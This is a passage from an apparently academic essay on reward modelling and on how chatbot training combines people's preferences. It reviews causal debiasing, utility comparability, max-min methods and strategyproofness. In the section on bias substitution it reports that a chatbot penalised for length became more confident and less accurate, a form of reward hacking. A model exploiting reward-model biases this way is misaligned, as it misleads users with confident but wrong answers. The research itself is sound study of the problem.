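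Bharadwaj and colleagues then created extra training pairs. They took answers that people had rejected, added one of the unwanted features, and labelled the result as worse than the answer people had chosen. After further training on these pairs, average disagreement fell to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

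In the failed cases, people mostly liked the lists, and the original reward models had favoured flattering answers less often than people did. Training against these features therefore moved the models further from human choices. A developer might still want less flattery than people choose, but she can't learn from a rewriting experiment whether a feature that influences people ought to count.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train a reward model to ignore unwanted features without having to list them. They ask a language model which qualities matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and have it write versions of an answer that are better or worse in one of these qualities. They also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model learns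 to ignore the remaining differences between them, including ones nobody thought of.

On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank answers correctly, the paper's best model scored 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method that also used artificial pairs. Most of the gain came from questions about safety and reasoning. On difficult conversations, some versions scored up to 3.3 points lower than the earlier method.

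The causal information comes from a language model's opinion about what makes an answer good, not from the evaluators. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowledge that the reward model got from the language model. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker language model and still found an improvement, which they take as evidence for the causal method itself. But the advantage over the earlier method fell from 5.3 points to 2.6, so the choice of language model seems to matter a good deal.

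Developers could also ask evaluators for their reasons, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tests this on simulated robot tasks with 200 to 2,000 comparisons. Ordinary methods soon stopped improving as the data grew, because more examples of the same kind reinforced their reliance on misleading features. A method that used the stated reasons kept improving. But people don't always know their reasons. A lawyer who chose the longer answer because it looked thorough might sincerely say she preferred its analysis.

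### When a correction moves the problem

Removing one misleading feature from a reward model can make the chatbot exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a penalty for long answers and compared it with one trained without the penalty.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
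| Average confidence the chatbot expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the chatbot's answers as intended, but the chatbot also became more confident and much less accurate. A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already tend to give confident answers higher scores. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. The penalty was a fixed amount per token rather than an estimate from rewritten answers, so this isn't a direct test of the causal methods.

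The more general criticism does apply to them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always tell whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or gone too far. This holds even if the tester knows the real quality of every answer, because the result also depends on which chatbot the developer starts from. To find out, the developer has to use the corrected reward model to train a chatbot, or at least to select among its answers, and then check for changes in quality and other features. None of the 30 published studies that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to establish that a correction had succeeded.

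Srivastava and colleagues did test how well their reward model selects answers. When their model and the earlier method each picked the best of 32 answers to the same prompt, GPT-4 preferred their model's pick 45% of the time and the earlier method's 22%, with ties in the rest. This is better evidence than a score on a fixed benchmark, but GPT-4 may have its own biases, and a win rate doesn't show which other features changed.

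### One person's reasons and another's

In the grant example, a developer could rewrite answers to find out why users disagree. She might learn that 15% of them choose answer x because it mentions the grant, while the other 85% dislike only the length of the passage. She could then cut the passage to one sentence and perhaps satisfy everybody. But if the majority dislikes any mention of the grant, the conflict remains. She would learn from the experiment that the mention makes low-income students much more likely to choose an answer and everyone else slightly less likely, but not how much the students' concern should count against the others' irritation.

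## Whether richer feedback makes different people's rewards comparable

Suppose a developer has enough feedback from Ann and Ben to know, for every pair of four answers, how often each of them picks one over the other. The developer fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and gets these scores.

| | x | y | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

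Nobody likes v more than x, or w more than y, so the choice is between x and y. Ann scores x 3 points higher than y, so she picks x 95% of the time. Ben scores y 2 points higher than x, so he picks y 88% of the time. If both have to get the same answer, the developer must decide how one of Ann's points compares with one of Ben's.

### Four ways to set the scale

The usual conventions give different results in this case. For the last row, suppose Ann would pay $3 to get x instead of y, and Ben would pay $20 to get y instead of x.

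| Convention | Ann's gain from x | Ben's gain from y | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the fitted scores as they are | 3 | 2 | x |
| Rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 1 | y |
| Divide by each person's standard deviation | 2.19 | 2 | x |
| Use willingness to pay | $3 | $20 | y |

Adding up the fitted scores assumes that everybody's choices are equally noisy. A score is a person's utility multiplied by her own β, and her choices reveal only the product. If Ann's β is 2 and Ben's is 1, her 3 points represent a utility gain of 1.5, and y is better. Ann's β may be higher only because she reads more carefully than Ben. Assuming a common β gives careless people less influence, which makes sense if everybody is judging the same fact, such as whether a program runs, but carelessness is a poor reason to give Ben's interests less weight.

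Rescaling each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1 treats the distance between their best and worst answers as equal for everybody, as relative utilitarianism does. The result here depends on w, an answer nobody needs. Without w, Ann's gain would be her whole range, and x and y would tie. In their work on distortion, Gölz and colleagues only cap how much one person can gain, without stretching anybody's range. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, also keep utilities within fixed limits, but they warn that this "does not imply measurability or comparability". Two people can both report the maximum even if one gains far more.

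Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's stated amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a utility function by a constant makes no difference. That is true for one person's utility, and they say they are optimising only the developer's preferences. But they divide five labellers' amounts by five different constants and then fit one model to all of them, which changes how much each labeller counts. If one labeller saw more dangerous errors, the division would shrink the amounts that ought to be large. Whitfill and Slocum find the smooth, single-peaked distribution of the rescaled amounts somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence because rescaling gives every labeller the same spread whatever the amounts meant.

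Comparing amounts of money without this division favours people to whom a dollar matters less. If Ann earns $20,000 a year and Ben earns $200,000, Ann's amount is 0.015% of her income and Ben's is 0.01% of his, so measuring by share of income would make x better again. Whitfill and Slocum assume that every extra dollar adds the same utility. This would make dollars a common unit in Caradonna and Raines's sense, but it doesn't settle whether Ann's dollar and Ben's should count equally.

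### Why choice data lead to weighted sums

Whatever scale the developer chooses, she also needs a formula f for combining the rewards. Adding 5 to all of Ben's scores changes none of his predicted choices, so Shirali and colleagues require f to give the same result whatever constants we add to each type of user's rewards. They show that f must then be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant (Proposition 3.1).

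The argument is short. In standard training, the chatbot's final answer probabilities depend on the differences between the answers' combined scores. Let r and s be the lists of rewards that two answers give to the different types of user, and let c be any list of constants. The training result stays the same only if

f(r + c) − f(s + c) = f(r) − f(s).

If we set s to zero and write g(r) for f(r) − f(0), this becomes g(r + c) = g(r) + g(c). Weighted sums are the only reasonably well-behaved functions with this property.

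As worded, the proposition requires only that the ranking of answers stay the same, which is slightly too weak to guarantee an affine function. The exponential of the sum of the rewards also keeps the ranking the same, and it isn't affine. But it ranks answers in the same order as the sum, so this exception doesn't change which answer is best.

This is close to d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem on unit comparability, which also requires the ranking to stay the same when a separate constant is added to each person's utility. Independence also holds, because f scores each answer using only that answer's rewards. Shirali and colleagues note that their proposition does not apply to the Borda count, because an answer's Borda score depends on the other answers.

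D'Aspremont and Gevers assume a common unit for gains, while Shirali and colleagues get one by using the same curve to relate rewards to choices for every type of user. If each type could have its own β, the developer would also have to allow a separate multiplier for each type. Doubling Ben's scores, for example, turns a 3-to-2 win for x into a 3-to-4 loss. The only weighted sums that rank the options the same way after any such change give weight to a single type, which is Sen's result for cardinal utilities without comparability.

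The proposition doesn't determine the weights, and by itself it permits negative ones. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because they think unequal ones need a strong justification. But they call the choice a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might favour disadvantaged people. Equal weights also count people's utilities equally only if the assumption about β holds. If Ann's β is really twice Ben's, a plain average counts her utility twice as much as his.

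### Protecting the worst-off group

Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe the most common ways of combining utilities as a single family, the power means, which runs from the average through the product to the minimum. Shirali and colleagues argue that choice data support only the average, but some researchers train chatbots on the minimum.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this in three steps.

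1. Start with several reward models, and assign each person to the one that best predicts her choices.
2. Refit each model to the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Calculate each group's average reward from the chatbot's current answers, adjust the chatbot to raise the lowest average, and repeat.

In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 users in two groups with different tastes. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained chatbot's answers to those of the original 7-billion-parameter model.

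| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, ten times as many people in the first group | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The last row shows how badly a single reward model can serve a minority. The middle row is the fairer comparison for the max-min method, which also seems to have been trained on groups of equal size. Compared with that row, the second group gains 8 percentage points under max-min and the first loses nothing. But the test used only 50 instructions and simulated users.

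The max-min method has to compare the groups' rewards to find the lowest, but choice data don't determine the level of each group's rewards. Suppose the chatbot can give Ann and Ben answer x some of the time and y the rest. With the scores in the first table, the method gives x 30% of the time, so that both have an average reward of 1.4. If we add 1 to all of Ben's scores, it gives x 50% of the time, and if we add 3, it gives x 90% of the time. All three versions predict Ben's choices equally well. In practice, the constant added to a person's scores may depend on accidents such as the reward model's starting values. The experiment shows that the method can help both groups when the fitted levels happen to be suitable, but it gives no reason to expect suitable levels in general.

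*MPO* (2025) relates the max-min method to training on a weighted sum of rewards, with the weights chosen to minimize the sum. Shirali and colleagues' objection still applies, because those weights depend on the arbitrary constants.

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a zero for everybody. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) sets each person's zero at the welfare they would get if the chatbot chose between two answers at random. If it chooses x over y with probability q, Ann's welfare is 3(q − 1/2) and Ben's is −2(q − 1/2). Adding a constant to either person's scores doesn't change these values, so the minimum now has a definite meaning. With this choice alone, the highest possible minimum is zero, which the chatbot achieves by setting q = 1/2. Over many prompts, it can often raise the minimum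 above zero by giving each person the answer they prefer on the prompts where they care more.

The developer can also set a floor, such as a rule that nobody should do worse overall than under random choice, which scores zero. Checking this floor doesn't require comparable units, because multiplying all of Ben's scores by ten doesn't change whether his total is below zero. Maximising the lowest total across people does require comparable units. Random choice is also a questionable zero for comparing how well off people are, because it treats a person who finds both answers useless as no worse off than a person who finds both excellent.

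Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on the real choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. They estimated how much each person valued 15 features of an answer and calculated the effects of several training methods. Both maximising the sum of utilities and ordinary preference training left some people worse off than random choice would. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people. The finding that some people do worse than under random choice is more secure than the estimate of the loss, because averaging people's welfare again assumes that equally reliable choices mean equal gains.

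### Rules that ignore everyone's scale

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids adding people's rewards, because the sum depends on the arbitrary scale of each person's rewards. Instead, it adapts voting rules that use only each person's ranking of the possible policies, where a policy specifies how often an AI system takes each action in each situation.

Because there are infinitely many policies, a policy's rank for Ann is measured as a volume, the share of all possible policies that she likes less. If x and y are the only answers, a policy is the share of the time that the chatbot gives x. Suppose Ann prefers x and Ben prefers y. Giving x 70% of the time is then better for Ann than 70% of policies, and better for Ben than 30% of them. Quantile fairness, which performed best in the paper's experiments, aims to choose a policy that ranks as high as possible for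 everybody. Here it gives x half the time, however strongly Ann or Ben feels.

They also adapt the proportional veto core, in which a group's power to block policies grows with its size. For example, 60% of people can block the chosen policy if they all prefer the same set of policies to it and that set makes up more than 40% of all policies.

These rules still compare shares of the policy space between people, and the comparison depends on what the space contains. Suppose we add an answer that Ann and Ben both consider as good as x. The policies now form a triangle instead of a line, and more of its area lies near the two answers Ann likes. Quantile fairness then gives y only about 29% of the time instead of 50%, although nobody's preferences have changed. Anyone who can add near-copies of an answer can therefore influence the result.

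Ignoring strength of preference also has a drawback. In the grant example, 15% of users gain 1.0 from an answer that mentions the grant and 85% lose 0.1. The Borda version of the method always leaves the grant out, as ordinary preference training does, while quantile fairness includes it half the time. Neither result would change if the minority's gain were a hundred times larger.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) puts off combining people's preferences. Its method learns a small set of reward functions that together explain people's conflicting judgements, and each one produces its own chatbot policy. This is useful when different people can be given different answers, but if everyone must get the same one, somebody still has to choose among the policies or mix them.

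### Whether preferences can justify a comparison

*The Sign Estimator*, by contrast, describes adding up users' utilities as justified under widely accepted axioms. The usual argument of this kind is a theorem by Harsanyi, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out and then criticises. If every person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and have the same beliefs, and the system follows any preference that everybody shares, then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions.

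The theorem doesn't fix the scale of each person's utilities. If we multiply Ben's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, the weighted sum stays the same, so it doesn't determine whether Ben gains more than Ann loses. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining somebody with an equal chance of becoming any of the people affected. But that person would need to know how being Ben with answer y compares with being Ann with answer x, which is the comparison we were looking for.

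Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such comparisons need a normative justification, which utility theory alone cannot provide, but they don't claim that the comparisons are impossible. If one person's refusal to wear a mask spares him some inconvenience and makes another person severely ill, we should give more weight to the illness because of what it does to a person. More choice data wouldn't help much here, because the first person might choose comfort as reliably as the second chooses health.

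Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the people who give feedback are often not the people with most at stake. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could reproduce copyrighted stories, most might say yes, but a precise measure of their enjoyment would not include the writers' losses. Labellers may also be judging whether an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, in which case the strength of their judgement doesn't measure their own welfare. The paper suggests that copyright holders could have a veto, and that judgements about harm could come mainly from the people most exposed to it.

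More broadly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people an AI system affects should negotiate standards for its role, instead of having the system maximise a combined preference. They think people will agree more easily on such standards than on a single scale for everybody's gains and losses. That seems right for many everyday rules. But where people disagree, the proposal sometimes relies on what they would agree to hypothetically, and to work that out we have to judge whose objection is more serious. Giving authors a veto already means judging that their claim outweighs the readers' enjoyment. So the proposal still requires comparisons between people, but it brings them into public discussion, where people can challenge them more easily than a constant in a training formula.

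Caradonna and Raines's common units, from August 2026, are a partial reply, though choosing between them may still require a normative judgement. These units also leave a separate constant undetermined for each person, so they would not provide the comparable levels that the max-min method requires.

### Exaggeration

People have a reason to overstate how much an answer matters to them if the developer uses their reports to decide the result. In the grant example, mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.065. If the majority reported a loss of 0.2 each instead of 0.1, the average would fall to −0.02 and the chatbot would leave the grant out. If everyone reported the maximum gain or loss of 1, the average would be 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.7, and the detailed reports would give the same result as a majority vote.

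People can exaggerate even when they aren't asked for a number. If someone loses 0.1 from x and β is 5, she would choose y about 62% of the time if she answered honestly, but she can choose it every time. After ten such choices, Aiyer and Shao's formula for repeated comparisons would give her loss as 0.59 instead of 0.1. If the developer used response times, she could exaggerate by clicking faster.

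Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who misrepresent their preferences when they choose between answers. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by doing this. They show that neither the max-min method nor a leading method that maximises the sum of estimated rewards is strategyproof. With the second method, a single dishonest labeller can make the result almost as bad as possible. In their example, she disagrees with everybody else and pretends to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. For instance, she might pretend to love bullet points if the answers she wants happen to contain many of them.

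They also prove that preventing this completely can reduce welfare. With k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare, so with five labellers the limit is a fifth. The proof uses a theorem on voting by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite to show that such a method must either follow one fixed labeller or only ever choose between two fixed options.

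Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. For each feature of an answer, it estimates how much weight each labeller gives the feature and takes the median. If three labellers give brevity weights of 1, 2 and 9, the average is 4 and the median is 2. If the third labeller pretends that her weight is 90, the average rises to 31 but the median stays at 2. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each labeller provides more comparisons. The proof assumes that the chatbot can adjust every feature independently of the others, which isn't true of brevity and thoroughness. Because the median doesn't depend on how far the extreme values are from the middle, it also limits the influence of honest extreme values, not just exaggerated ones. In the grant example, the median user loses 0.1 from the mention, so the method would leave the mention out.

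Plain comparisons are harder to exploit because each one records only which answer a labeller prefers, not how strongly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show this for a chatbot that always chooses between two answers. If labellers always choose the answer they prefer, and the training prompts match those the chatbot meets in use, ordinary preference training has the same effect on everybody's welfare as letting a randomly drawn labeller decide each case. Nobody can then gain by lying, because a labeller's vote counts equally however strongly she feels. This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, who examine methods that estimate each labeller's rewards separately and so respond to how strong they seem. With more than two answers, a labeller can help her favourite by voting insincerely against a strong rival, as voters can under the Borda count.

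Letting a random labeller decide can also lose almost all of the achievable welfare. The worst cases resemble the grant example. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which option was better but differed in how strongly they preferred it. Those estimated strengths again assume the same level of choice noise for everyone.

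Economists also discourage exaggeration by charging people for their influence. Each person pays what her report costs everybody else. With Ann's $3 for x and Ben's $20 for y, the developer would choose y and charge Ben $3. Ann could get x by claiming that it was worth $25 to her, but she would then pay $20 for something she values at $3. Several researchers have adapted such payments to preference training, although Kleine Buening and colleagues think they are often impractical. The payments make honest reporting best for both people, but y still wins, even if Ben would pay more only because he is richer.
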